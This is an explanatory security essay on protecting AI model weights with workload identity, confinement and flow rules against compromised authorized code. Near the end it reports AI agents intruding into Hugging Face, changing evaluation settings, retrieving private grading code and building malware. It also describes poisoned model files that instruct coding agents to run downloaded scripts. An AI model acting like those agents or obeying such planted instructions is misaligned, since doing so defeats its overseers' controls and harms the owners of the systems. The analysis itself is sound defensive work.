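# Whether fine-grained workload identity protects model weights from authorized but compromised code

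## How a cluster job proves its identity and gets access to model weights

Workload identity controls which programs in a computer cluster can reach which data. The cluster issues a short-lived cryptographic credential to each running program, or job, and other systems check that credential before they grant the job access. A company that trains and serves AI models can use workload identity to let each job load only the model weights it needs. This works well against a job with the wrong identity, but it is much less clear how far it helps when a job has the right identity and its code serves an attacker, perhaps because someone slipped a malicious library into it or exploited a bug in it. Any scheme that decides access by identity has difficulty with such authorized but compromised code.

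### What weights are and who might steal them

Weights are the numbers a model learns during training. Anyone who has them, knows how the model's layers fit together and can pay for enough computing power can run the model. RAND (2024), an American research organization, contrasted the high cost of training a model with the low cost of running one. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both from 2023. RAND estimated that running a model of that kind cost, at the time, less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words). A thief also escapes the developer's monitoring and usage restrictions, so RAND treats theft as a possible danger to the public as well as a commercial loss. RAND counts at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly.

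A model with one trillion weights, each stored in 16 bits (two bytes), takes up 2 terabytes (TB). RAND expects this size to make theft easier to notice or prevent. A model's design, by contrast, is small enough for an engineer to memorize.

How much protection is enough depends on the attacker. RAND proposed five security levels, SL1 to SL5, and attached a list of measures to each. The definitions go by whom a system can probably stop:

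- SL1: amateurs, including hobbyist hackers and anyone running untargeted mass attacks.
- SL2: professional hackers who attack opportunistically, with moderate effort or no particular target.
- SL3: cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders such as a disgruntled employee.
- SL4: most standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies.
- SL5: most of the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet reach this level.

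RAND's threat model for SL2 excludes insiders. A compromised job that can read the weights is much like an insider because it already has legitimate access, so the problem belongs mainly to SL3 and above. But it can also arise at SL2, since an opportunist who gets malicious code into a popular software library may end up inside such a job without targeting it.

### An example cluster and its shared password

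A hypothetical cluster has 400 types of job and one model, whose weights fill 2 TB. A job type is a program with its configuration, and the cluster may run many copies of it at once on its machines, called nodes. Twelve types, called reader jobs, need the raw weights. They might include the servers that answer users' requests and the fine-tuning runs that train the model further. The other 388 types do work such as preparing data, plotting results and running tests. Many of them are caller jobs, which send requests to the model through an interface and never receive its weights. The figure of twelve is an assumption, but a small number is plausible because RAND observes that most uses of a model's weights do not require flexible read access to the whole set.

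The simplest way to protect the weights in this cluster is to put a password on the storage system that holds them and give every job a copy. An attacker who compromises any one of the 400 job types can then use the password to fetch all 2 TB of weights.

Shared passwords also cause more ordinary problems. *Solving the Bottom Turtle* (Feldman, Fox and colleagues, 2020), a book by engineers who work on workload identity, describes how such secrets end up in source code and from there in public repositories. After a leak, every service has to switch to the new password at the same time, and a service that misses the change may stop working. Moving the password into a secure vault doesn't solve the problem, because each job then needs another secret to open the vault, and that secret needs protecting too, and so on.

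A job doesn't need a starting secret if a system outside its control confirms its identity. The cloud provider or a chip in the machine can confirm the node's identity, and the node's operating system can identify the processes running on it.

### How SPIFFE names a job

SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is an open standard built on this idea. It is a project of the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, an industry body for open-source cloud software. SPIRE is the standard's reference implementation. Other systems serve a similar purpose, including the service accounts in Kubernetes (a widely used program for scheduling jobs on clusters) and in Amazon's and Google's clouds. Administrators can map SPIFFE names directly onto these accounts.

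Under the SPIFFE specification, each workload has a name called a SPIFFE ID. A fine-tuning job in the example cluster might have the ID `spiffe://lab.example/finetune/chat`. Here `lab.example` is the trust domain, the organization or environment whose keys sign the credentials that carry the name. The administrator decides what the path, `/finetune/chat`, means.

A name alone proves nothing, so the job also needs a SPIFFE Verifiable Identity Document, or SVID. The SVID contains the SPIFFE ID, a signature from the trust domain's authority, and usually a public key. The job holds the matching private key, which it can use to show that the document is its own. An SVID is either an X.509 certificate (the kind that websites use) or a signed token called a JWT. SPIFFE recommends certificates wherever possible, because an attacker who intercepts a token in transit can reuse it to impersonate the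 job. Both expire quickly. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Server Configuration Reference* gives default lifetimes of one hour for certificates and five minutes for tokens.

### From submission to credential

Before anyone submits the job, an administrator writes a registration entry on the SPIRE server, the central machine that signs credentials. The entry pairs a SPIFFE ID with a set of selectors, which are properties that a process must have in order to receive that ID. It also names a parent, usually the node or group of nodes where the job may run. *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment* (Vega, 2020) gives the example of a payments service that must run on an Amazon machine in a particular security group, in the Kubernetes namespace "payments" (a named partition of the cluster), under the service account "pay-svc", and from a container image with a specified ID. A container image is the packaged software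 from which the cluster starts a job.

Next, each node has to prove its identity. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes this step for a machine rented from Amazon. A small program on the node, called the SPIRE agent, gets an identity document from Amazon and passes it to the SPIRE server. The server checks with Amazon that the document is genuine and can look up other facts about the machine, such as its tags. On a company's own hardware, a private key inside a security chip can serve the same purpose as Amazon's document. If the check succeeds, the server issues the agent its own SVID and sends it only the registration entries for that node.

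The agent then requests certificates for all of these entries and caches them, so the fine-tuning job's credential can be on the node before the job starts. This saves time, but it also concentrates identities on the node. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has shown that an attacker with full control of a node can collect them.

An engineer submits the fine-tuning job, and the scheduler starts its container on a node with free processors. Once running, the job connects to the agent through a local socket, a channel that exists only inside that machine, and requests its identity. It supplies no password and doesn't need to specify its own name.

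The agent queries the operating system's kernel to identify the calling process. Plugins look up that process's properties, such as the user account it runs under. They also query the Kubernetes component on the node for the job's namespace, its service account and the cryptographic hash of its container image, a value that changes if anyone alters the image. If the process has every property required by one of the agent's registration entries, the agent gives it the SVID, the private key and a bundle of public keys for checking other jobs' credentials.

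How finely identities distinguish between jobs depends on the registration entries. Unit 42 illustrates registration with an entry that has just two selectors, the namespace "default" and the service account "default". Any job that ran under both would receive the same identity. If 200 of the example cluster's 400 job types ran that way, they would again share one credential, though with better cryptographic protection. Adding the image hash as a selector improves on this by tying the identity to particular software.

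Even so, the hash describes only the image the container started from. An approved image that already contains a malicious library has the hash the agent expects, and a process that an attacker takes over later keeps its original namespace, account and image. Vega lists continuous verification of every workload's integrity among the goals of SPIFFE and SPIRE, but the comparison covers only the selectors, so it detects neither kind of compromise.

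### At the weight store

Once it has its SVID, the fine-tuning job connects to the weight store, the system that holds the 2 TB file. The connection uses mutual TLS, a version of the protocol behind secure websites in which both sides present certificates. The job presents its SVID. The store verifies the certificate's signature, checks that the certificate has not expired, and reads the SPIFFE ID. It then checks the ID against a policy, which in the example cluster is a list of twelve IDs. The fine-tuning job's ID is on the list, so the store sends the weights.

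A job can use its SVID even when the storage software cannot read SVIDs. As Vega notes, it can use the SVID to log in to a vault and retrieve a secret, or to assume a role in Amazon's access system that has permission to read the file.

Unlike with the shared password, only the twelve job types on the list, or 3 percent of the total, can now fetch the weights. An attacker who compromises one of the other 388 gets a valid credential, but the store refuses it. The risk may fall by less than 97 percent, since the twelve probably include the servers that handle requests from outside. The store's log can also show which job type read the file, and an administrator can remove one ID from the list without affecting the other 399 types.

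The expiry date also helps, mostly against an attacker who copies a credential and tries to use it later. It does little to interrupt a theft already under way, because a credential lasts one hour by default and 2 TB takes about 27 minutes to transfer at 10 gigabits per second.

### Who is asking, may it read, and where may the data go

The weight store used the SVID to authenticate the job, which means establishing who is asking, and the list of twelve IDs to authorize it, which means deciding whether it may have what it asks for. Vega states that SPIFFE and SPIRE deal only with authentication and that access policy is outside their scope. A cluster could therefore issue correct credentials to all 400 job types and still let every one of them read the weights, if someone wrote the store's policy carelessly.

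*A Zero Trust Architecture Model for Access Control in Cloud-Native Applications* (Chandramouli and Butcher, 2023), guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also treats identity and access as separate requirements. Each service should present a short-lived credential that others can verify cryptographically, and services should then use that identity to enforce detailed access rules. Workload identity therefore establishes which service is making a request, and the access policy relies on that identity to decide whether to allow it. The rules can be quite narrow. In one of the paper's examples, a service can call another only to read, and only on a single path.

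Neither check covers what happens to the data afterwards. Information flow control does, and NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a standard catalog of safeguards, defines it as regulating where information can travel within and between systems, as opposed to who may access it. The methods NIST lists differ in kind from a credential check, and include hardware that lets data pass in only one direction, filters that inspect a message's structure or content, and human review. SPIRE is free to download, but NIST says the more advanced filtering is generally not available in off-the-shelf commercial products.

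Identity can also help restrict outbound traffic. Chandramouli and Butcher describe egress proxies, gateways that apply policy to requests leaving the cluster. A gateway that can identify the sending job could refuse every outbound connection from the fine-tuning job. But if the job has a legitimate reason to send data out, its identity is not enough to distinguish a progress report from a piece of the model. By then the store has already released the weights, and the job has all 2 TB in memory and whatever network connections the cluster allows it.

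## Why a job that can read the weights can also leak them

Suppose an attacker gets code into the example cluster's fine-tuning job, one of the twelve job types on the weight store's list. There is a short argument that the job's identity then gives the weights no protection:

1. The store decides whether to send the weights by checking the job's credential against its list.
2. Any code that runs inside the job can use the job's credential.
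3. An attacker can get code into the job without changing the properties that earned the job its credential.
4. So the store will send the weights to a job under the attacker's control exactly as it would to an honest one.
5. Code inside the job can then send the weights anywhere that the job can send data.

Step 4 follows from steps 1 to 3, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to dispute step 1, 2, 3 or 5.

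### Where the argument might fail

Once a job has loaded the weights for its own work, malicious code in the job can copy them from memory without contacting the store again. The store's log then shows one ordinary read by an approved job. The store could check more than the credential, for example by counting reads and refusing a fine-tuning run that fetches the 2 TB file twice, but that would only catch an attacker who fetches the file again.

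As step 2 describes, ordinary operating systems grant rights to a process as a whole. The SPIRE agent likewise identifies the process that calls it, not the library inside that process that made the call. Engineers can weaken this step by splitting up the job. If the code that downloads and parses training data runs as a separate process under its own user account, the agent can distinguish that process from the rest of the job and give it an identity that the store will refuse. A bug in the parser then exposes the training data but probably not the weights. This works for any code that doesn't need the weights, but not for the numerical library that multiplies them.

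A stricter identity seems most likely to help at step 3. If the fine-tuning job's registration entry includes the hash of its container image, an attacker can no longer swap in a different image, and a new library release can't enter the job's image until somebody builds and approves another one. But the approved image may itself be compromised, and the hash doesn't cover anything the job loads after it starts.

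An October 2026 attack on LiteLLM, a popular Python package for sending requests to AI models, shows both gaps. The Hacker News' *LiteLLM Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Delivering Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (2026) reports that the attackers used the GitHub accounts of three LiteLLM engineers, apparently with stolen access tokens. They started the release of version 1.107.0 from one account and approved it from another. The poisoned version went out through the usual channels as a Python package and Docker images. An administrator who built a job on it and then registered the hash would have tied the job's identity to the malware.

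The package carried two malicious programs, which Python launched at startup, before a program had imported LiteLLM. The first collected cloud tokens, private keys and environment variables. Where LiteLLM was running as a gateway to AI models, this program also targeted the gateway's saved credentials and model configuration. It sent all this in a compressed archive to a web address that resembled the project's own. The second was a backdoor that checked a GitHub page every hour and ran whatever Python code the attacker supplied.

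Workload identity protects better against the credential stealer than against the backdoor. A stolen SVID soon expires, and a job with no permanent cloud token leaves less to steal. The backdoor doesn't need to steal a credential because it runs inside the job, which can keep renewing its certificate for as long as it runs. The code the backdoor fetches was never in the image, so the image's hash still matches.

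Short-lived credentials might have helped earlier in the attack. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) traces the stolen tokens to a leaked master key that nobody had revoked. As part of the cleanup, users were also advised to pin their installations to the earlier version 1.106.2 by its digest (hash).

A stricter policy than hashing is to examine all the code that runs near the weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the highest RAND level, proposes this. Machines in the part of the network that holds the weights would run only code that had been tested and cryptographically signed, and nobody could type in and run new code interactively. This would make step 3 much harder for an attacker but not impossible, because signed code can contain bugs that the testers missed. The draft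 also notes that current AI chips have no mechanism against composition attacks, in which an attacker gets data out by combining operations that are each authorized. For example, an attacker could combine copying a block of memory with sending a block of memory over the network, both of which a large training run does constantly.

Step 5 depends on how the cluster is built and has little to do with the credential. A compromised job with no outbound connection holds the weights but may have nowhere to send them. NIST's control on information flow, AC-4, governs where data can travel, "in contrast to who is allowed to access the information", in the text that Thiergart and colleagues reproduce. The weight store's list restricts who can access the weights, and steps 1 to 4 describe how an attacker satisfies that restriction. A restriction on where data can travel, such as a ban on all connections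 from the reader jobs to the internet, applies equally to honest and malicious code.

A compromised job that can read the weights may therefore not always be able to leak them, but only a restriction on where data can go would stop it.

### The confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes this difficulty. It assumes that a system already prevents all unauthorized access, and that a customer gives data to a program someone else owns. The program may still do its work badly or pass the data to its owner. The customer can see wrong results, but a leak generally leaves no evidence. Lampson called the task of preventing such leaks the confinement problem.

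A compromised reader job fits this description if the AI company is the customer and the attacker is the program's real owner. Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three categories, all of which have counterparts in the example cluster:

- *Storage channels* are places where the program can leave data for an outsider to collect. A shared scratch directory would do, as would a log file.
- *Legitimate channels* are outputs that the program has to produce. In the 1973 paper the example is the bill for the program's services, which might encode a few bits or tens of bits. An inference server's replies to users can carry far more.
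- *Covert channels* are effects that nobody intended for communication. A program can alternate between heavy computing and heavy disk use, and another program on the same machine can read the pattern from changes in the machine's speed.

Some storage channels look harmless. Suppose a system refuses to let one program write to a file while another is reading it. A malicious program can signal a 1 by opening the file for reading and a 0 by leaving it closed. A cooperating program tries to open the same file for writing and checks whether the attempt succeeds. Two more files act as clocks, showing when each program is ready for the next bit. The malicious program can therefore transmit any message with only permission to read.

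A channel like this is slow. At an assumed 1,000 bits per second, sending 2 TB of weights would take about 500 years, though a 256-bit encryption key would take only about a quarter of a second. The size of the weights therefore gives some protection, provided that the cluster closes the fast channels and the attacker cannot get the same weights by stealing a small secret such as a key.

Lampson also asked what it would take to confine a program completely. Forbidding it to call any other program would be enough, but this is impractical because it rules out even calls to the operating system. A weaker rule, called transitivity, requires any program it calls to be trusted or confined as well. In the example cluster, the twelve reader jobs probably send logs, measurements and saved copies of their work to other services. The weight store would refuse requests from those services because none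 is on its list, but each of them could receive the weights from a compromised reader job and pass them on. The sensitive programs therefore include these services as well as the twelve reader jobs.

For outputs that a program cannot do without, Lampson proposes masking, in which the customer determines everything that goes into the channel. A company can partly mask a training run's progress report by fixing its length and the time it leaves, so that malicious code controls only a few numbers. Masking the report fully would make it useless, because the company would already know its contents. Covert channels are harder to mask, because the operating system may have to slow the program down or generate fake disk activity to hide the real pattern. For customers who can accept some leakage, Lampson mentions a less demanding alternative, putting an upper bound on how much a channel can carry.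 This suits a 2 TB secret well, because losing a small part of it is much less serious than losing all of it.

### Trojan horses and mandatory flow rules

Researchers working on military computers knew this difficulty as the Trojan horse problem. A Trojan horse is a program that does something useful but also contains hidden functions that exploit the permissions of whoever runs it. Discretionary access control restricts access according to the identity of the user or process that requests it, and anyone who obtains the information can pass it along. *A Guide to Understanding Discretionary Access Control in Trusted Systems* (Jordan, 1987), a handbook from the US National Computer Security Center, calls this reliance on identity a "fundamental flaw" because on most systems a program inherits all the rights of the user who runs it, so identity checks don't stop a Trojan horse.

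The guide's example has an honest user, Doe, and a dishonest one, Drake. Doe owns a sensitive file that its access list allows only Doe to read. Drake writes a utility program with a hidden function and creates an empty file that Doe's programs may write to and Drake's may read. Drake then persuades Doe to try the utility. It works perfectly, but while running under Doe's identity it also copies the sensitive file into Drake's file. The files' access lists permitted both the read and the write, so the copying broke no access rule.

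In the cluster, the fine-tuning job corresponds to Doe and the poisoned library to the utility. Drake's file could be the attacker's online storage account, set to accept uploads from anyone. The weight store's access list has no effect on that account's settings.

"Discretionary" can describe the weight store even though an administrator writes its list and the jobs cannot change it, because Jordan counts centralized administration among the possible forms of discretionary control. The flaw also doesn't depend on who wrote the list, and it was present even though Doe's list was correct.

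One remedy in the guide is to run each process in a small domain that contains only the objects it needs, so a Trojan horse can reach only those objects. The store's list of twelve does this for the weights, but it can't protect them from a Trojan horse in a reader job, because a reader job needs the weights. When the threat is very high, Jordan advises assuming that unevaluated software contains Trojan horses and not relying on discretionary control alone.

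The stronger remedy is a mandatory rule about where data may flow. It comes from a mathematical model that Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, began at the Mitre Corporation, a US research organization. Bell (1974), in *Secure Computer Systems*, a later volume of the same series, gives the version described here. Every object, such as a file or a printer, has a security level that consists of a classification *c* and a set of categories *K*. Every running program has a current level of the same form. One level dominates another if its classification is at least as high and its categories include all of the other's:

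(*c*₁, *K*₁) dominates (*c*₂, *K*₂) when *c*₁ ≥ *c*₂ and *K*₁ ⊇ *K*₂.

A program whose current level is *L* must then obey three conditions, known together as the star property:

- It may read an object only if *L* dominates the object's level.
- It may add to an object without reading it only if the object's level dominates *L*.
- It may both read and write an object only if the object's level equals *L*.

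The star property forbids a program from both reading a high-level file and writing to a low-level one, because it might copy the first into the second. The low-level file's label would then be wrong, and the system would have lost control of the information. The rule applies even to a program that would never make such a copy. If Doe's file is sensitive and Drake's is not, the Trojan horse can still read Doe's file, but the system blocks it from writing to Drake's.

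If the weights have a high security level and the internet a low one, a fine-tuning run could almost operate under the star property, because its main output is another set of weights at the same high level. Only its progress reports would be a problem. An inference server could not operate at all, because it has to read the weights and then send answers to users at a low level, which the star property forbids.

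Bell provides for such cases by exempting trusted programs, but only after someone has demonstrated that they will not mix high-level information into low-level objects. That is probably infeasible to demonstrate for a big inference server that includes many outside libraries, and a compromise would falsify the demonstration. A better design keeps the inference server under the star property and exempts a separate program that inspects or limits what leaves, and that is small enough for engineers to examine thoroughly. NIST's discussion of AC-4 similarly mentions trustworthy mechanisms for assigning new security labels to information.

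The star property governs only access to objects, so a program that obeys all three conditions can still leak data through covert channels such as the speed of the machine, which is not an object.

### Honest programs that misuse their authority

An attacker can sometimes get data out of a program that contains no malicious code. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare's compiler recorded usage statistics in a file in the system directory, so the operating system gave it permission to write there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records.

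Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it acted on authority from both the user and the company and had no way to specify which it was using. The compiler was an honest program whose caller caused the harm. The paper describes Trojan horses, where an honest caller runs a program that causes harm, as the "companion problem".

A confused deputy could expose the weights too. Suppose one of the twelve reader jobs converts model files between formats, and any job can ask it to convert a file and choose the output directory. A plotting job, which the weight store would refuse, could name the 2 TB file as the input and its own directory as the output. The store would log a valid read by the conversion job, just as it would for a Trojan horse.

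The remedies are different, however. Hardy recommended capabilities, tokens that identify a file and carry permission to use it. A caller who wanted the compiler to write to a file would have to supply a capability for that file, and the Tymshare user had none for the billing records. In the cluster, the conversion job could likewise open the input file with the plotting job's permission instead of its own, and the store would refuse. Workload identity makes this easier if the request carries the original caller's identity. But this wouldn't stop malicious code in the conversion job, which could wait for an approved caller to request a legitimate conversion and then keep a copy.

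### Other ways approved code turns hostile

Attackers can get into a reader job through a poisoned dependency such as LiteLLM, but also through a model file, because loading one can run code. In November 2026 the software company JFrog found a fake model on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) explains that the model's configuration file pointed to the attacker's Python code. Anyone who loaded the model with custom code enabled would run a credential stealer before any weights loaded.

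An AI agent had built this fake model, and the stealer ran on the agent's own machine fourteen seconds after the upload. It took the agent's API key and a database password and posted them publicly. JFrog found no sign of another victim. The stealer sent the data out through Hugging Face itself, which is more worrying than the damage. A cluster that downloads public models may well permit connections to Hugging Face, in which case a list of approved destinations would not have blocked the theft.

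Three days later, the security firm malspark reported another batch of files, which had reached more people. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports 2,428 downloads across five models. Two of the files had a Windows remote-access program attached after the weights, and the template that formats each prompt made the model begin its replies with a command to unpack and run it. The other three contained instructions for AI coding agents to download and run a script whenever the user typed "What is". An agent that obeyed would first act as a confused deputy, using its own permissions for a stranger, and would then be running hostile code.

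An image hash does not cover any of these files if the job downloads them after it starts. Thiergart and colleagues propose holding all outside data in a separate staging area until screening is complete, though they concede that the best available detection is not good enough against sophisticated attackers.

Inference servers are exposed differently because many accept input from strangers. A bug in how a server handles that input may let an attacker run code under the server's identity. In August 2025, researchers at the security company Wiz disclosed a chain of flaws in Triton, Nvidia's inference server, that could let an outsider take it over without a password. They listed theft of the server's models among the possible consequences. Although this was a research demonstration rather than an actual theft, it is close to the scenario in the numbered argument, in which an attacker gains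 control of a server that has a legitimate copy of the weights.

An insider who can edit the code of a job that reads the weights doesn't need a bug to leak them. The clearest public example of insider tampering comes from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, which confirmed in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with a research team's model training. ByteDance did not report that the intern took any weights, but someone who can change what a training run does may also be able to change where it sends its results. Requiring a second person to approve each change makes this harder, although the LiteLLM attackers got past an approval step by controlling two accounts.

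An AI agent may misuse its access without any outside attacker. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Researchers and policymakers worry about AI models breaking containment*, covered the concern that followed a July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026) quotes an OpenAI account of another incident that month, in which five agents ran commands on OpenAI's own research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. An agent composes its commands while it runs, so nobody can review them when approving the image. Thiergart and colleagues class AI models that try to sabotage research or copy themselves out as a distinct kind of insider threat.

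Job identity can help protect the weights from a misbehaving agent. An agent normally reaches its model through an interface, so the program that carries out its commands can run as a caller job with no right to read the weights. The SL5 draft similarly places experiments written by AI models outside the area that holds the weights. Job identity no longer provides this protection if the agent is allowed to edit a reader job's code or submit its own reader job, because its code then runs under an identity that the store allows to read the weights.

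There is no known public case of compromised code using a job's valid access to steal the weights of a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time. The leaks RAND counts involved models from Meta and Mistral, and both appear to have begun with people who had legitimately received a copy. The largest reported campaigns to copy frontier models did not involve weights either. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that US agencies accused six China-based companies of extracting capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok through distillation. Distillation means training one model on another's answers, so it needs only the access that a caller job has.

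The lack of a public case is only weak evidence that such thefts don't happen. Copying a file leaves the original in place, the read looks normal in the store's log, and a company that discovers a theft may keep it quiet. But the data that attackers and agents are known to have taken in these incidents was small, such as tokens, passwords and grading code. Malicious code can send out a token in a single web request, while sending 2 TB of weights would take far longer.

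## Reducing the number of jobs that can read the weights

The main argument for job identity is that it lets a company limit how many jobs can read the weights, although it can't stop a compromised reader job from copying them. Nobody can keep attackers out of all 400 job types in the example cluster because, as Feldman and colleagues warn, any software a company writes or buys will probably have vulnerabilities at some point. If only a few job types can read the weights, most break-ins will happen in jobs that have no access to them.

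The blast radius of a job or node is everything an attacker can reach after compromising it. Because of the weight store's list, the weights are now in the blast radius of twelve job types, down from 400.

A company can reduce that number further by listing every job type that can read each model, giving each job type its own identity, and removing unused read access. It can then put the model behind a narrow interface, so that many of the remaining jobs can call the model instead of reading its weights.

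### Listing the readers

The weight store's list covers only that store. Other copies of the weights may be in backups, on researchers' disks or in checkpoints, the snapshots that a training run saves so that it can restart after a failure. The inventory therefore has to start from the copies and record which job types can read each one.

*ByteCheckpoint* (Wan, Han et al., 2024) describes the system that saves and loads checkpoints at ByteDance. It reports that, over six months, jobs had to rearrange a checkpoint to fit a different set of processors 1,870 times to resume pretraining (the first and largest stage of training), 13,080 times to move a model between training stages, and 19,844 times to evaluate a model. Evaluation accounted for 57 percent of these reads, although many evaluations need only the model's answers.

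ByteDance's engineers used to submit a separate job each time they needed to rearrange the weights in a checkpoint. The job downloaded the checkpoint, converted it and uploaded a new copy. An inventory that listed only training, evaluation and inference would have missed these conversion jobs, even though they read every weight. With ByteCheckpoint, the training or evaluation job rearranges the weights as it loads them, so no separate job needs to read them. The engineers made this change for speed, because the conversion jobs took between ten and thirty minutes on average.

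Checkpoints contain the optimizer's saved state as well as the model file. The training program uses this state to update the weights, and Wan and colleagues note that it can include a second copy of the model at higher precision. A job allowed to read only the optimizer files may therefore still be able to read the weights.

The inventory should also include people who can use a reader job's identity. *How Google protects its production services* (2024) explains that members of a production role, an identity that can run jobs, can read the role's data and execute code with its authority. Anyone with the same access to a reader job's identity can get the weights.

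### Removing access that goes unused

Once the list is complete, each job type on it needs its own identity, so that the store's log shows which job types use their permission to read the weights. A job type that has not read them for six months probably doesn't need the permission.

RAND expects this kind of pruning as early as SL2, where the security team tracks which people, services and processes can reach what and frequently removes unneeded permissions. Signatories of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025, available on the site *AI Act Documents*) promise to authorize only the software and people that require access to unreleased weights and to check this at least every six months. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), adds that people should have access only for as long as they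 need it. The same rule suits jobs, so a week-long fine-tuning run can have a permission that expires after a week.

Removing permissions that the access log shows as unused can block jobs that are needed but rarely run. A job that restores the model after a disk failure might not run for a year, and the company would discover the missing permission only when it needed to restore the model. It is safer to keep such a job off the list and have a procedure for adding it briefly. Google has a similar procedure for staff, in which an eligible employee requests temporary membership in a role, a colleague approves it, and the membership typically lapses in less than a day.

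The bigger limitation is that the log shows whether a job reads the weights, but not whether it needs to. If an evaluation job reads all 2 TB every night, pruning will never remove it, even if the job only needs the model's answers to a list of test questions, so somebody has to redesign the job. The table shows one hypothetical way to reduce the example cluster's readers from twelve to three.

| Present reader job types | Number | Change | Readers left |
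|---|---|---|---|
| Public and internal inference servers | 2 | Staff use the same service as customers | 1 |
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning runs | 3 | One training service accepts data and settings but no code | 1 |
| Benchmark tests, safety tests and scoring of training data | 3 | They send requests to the inference server | 0 |
| Format conversion | 1 | Jobs convert the weights while loading them | 0 |
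| Backup | 1 | It copies the encrypted file and has no key | 0 |
| Debugging and research on the model's internals | 2 | Both move into one isolated environment | 1 |

### How much the reduction is worth

Let *q* be the chance that an attacker compromises a given reader within a year. If these events are independent, the chance that all *n* readers escape is the product of their separate chances of escaping. The chance that at least one reader falls is therefore

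*P* = 1 − (1 − *q*₁)(1 − *q*₂) … (1 − *qₙ*).

There seem to be no public data for estimating *q* for jobs in an AI cluster, so every input below is an assumption. The comparisons are more informative than the percentages.

| Assumed yearly risk | 400 readers | 12 readers | 3 readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% for each reader | 33% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| The same, plus 1% for a base image that all jobs share | 33.7% | 2.2% | 1.3% |

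In the first row, the risk is nearly proportional to the number of readers as long as it stays small. Going from 400 readers to 12 cuts the risk from one in three to about one in eighty, a large gain for mostly administrative work. Going from 12 to 3 cuts it by another factor of four.

That last step is less certain than it looks in the table, because *q* may not stay at 0.1 percent. The three remaining readers do work that twelve used to do, so they may run more code and accept requests from more places. If consolidation raised *q* to 0.4 percent for each of the three, *P* would be 1.2 percent again and the company would have gained nothing. A merger is worthwhile only if the combined reader is simpler, or more carefully built, than the jobs it replaces.

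The second row adds a base image, the shared operating system and libraries on which all the cluster's containers are built. An attacker who poisons it gets into every reader at once, much as the poisoned LiteLLM release would have entered any image built on it. The formula becomes 1 − (1 − 0.01)(1 − *q*)ⁿ. Going from 12 readers to 3 now reduces the risk only from 2.2 to 1.3 percent, and even a single reader would leave it at 1.1 percent, because removing readers doesn't reduce the 1 percent risk from the image.

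Giving each reader its own base image can increase the risk of theft, because an attacker needs only one reader to steal the weights. With three separate images, each carrying an independent 1 percent risk, the total risk from images would be about 3 percent. Separate images help if they are smaller and change less often. The best choice is probably one small image that the readers share with each other but not with the other 388 job types, so that nobody adds software the readers don't need, such as a plotting library.

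At SL3, RAND also recommends that code with access to the weights use as little external code as possible, and only external code that is well established and highly trusted. RAND says that popular machine-learning platforms would probably fail the strict review it wants at SL4 because they depend on so many other packages, and that securing or replacing them would take a very significant effort. A shared library creates the same exposure as a shared image. For instance, ByteCheckpoint serves several training frameworks, so a malicious change to it could reach training jobs that have separate identities.

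Both rows of the table assume that break-ins happen at random, but an attacker who wants the weights will find out which jobs can read them and concentrate on those. If that effort raises *q* to 5 percent for each of the 12 readers, *P* rises to 46 percent. Taking read access away from the other 388 job types doesn't lower this figure, because the attacker isn't targeting them. Removing their access may still have helped, since an attacker with 400 readers to choose from could have picked the weakest. Cutting the 12 readers to 3 helps more clearly. It lowers *P* to 14 percent a year, which is still a high chance of losing control over a job that holds a frontier model.

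The blast-radius argument therefore holds well for SL2 opportunists, who break in wherever they can, but much less well for the deliberate attackers of SL3 and above. Against deliberate attackers, the most important factors are how hard it is to compromise each job that can still read the weights and how much data a compromised job can send out.

### RAND's permitted interfaces

At SL3, RAND calls for keeping the list of authorized staff short and denying even those staff direct read access to any copy of the weights, because anyone who can read a file can trivially copy it. They work with the weights only through an interface that makes copying difficult. RAND suggests three kinds of interface and lets the security team reject some or add others.

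Interface A is a set of functions that the security team has reviewed and certified as hard to abuse. The function for ordinary use accepts text and returns only tokens or logits, the model's scores for each possible next token. RAND suggests two more functions for fine-tuning, which would be open only to trusted researchers and would not return any weights. One accepts embedding vectors, the lists of numbers that represent text inside the model, and returns the output of the final layer. The other accepts gradients for that final layer, which describe how its output should change, and returns the corresponding gradients for the inputs.

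Certifying such a function takes more than checking that it doesn't copy the file. RAND's first example is code that returns a single weight by its position. Each call reveals almost nothing, but a program can call it a trillion times. The second is code that runs the model with any loss function the caller supplies and returns the loss. A loss function normally measures how far the model's answer is from the right one. But if the supplied function can refer to the weights, the caller can define the "loss" as weight number 5,000, then 5,001, and so on.

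With interface B, researchers can run whatever code they like next to the weights, but the environment limits the code's total output, for example to less than 1 percent of the weights' size per year. Interface C gives engineers complete freedom on a network with no outside connections, in a room where nobody may carry storage devices in or out. RAND finds interface C promising for the most flexible work but costly and hard to scale.

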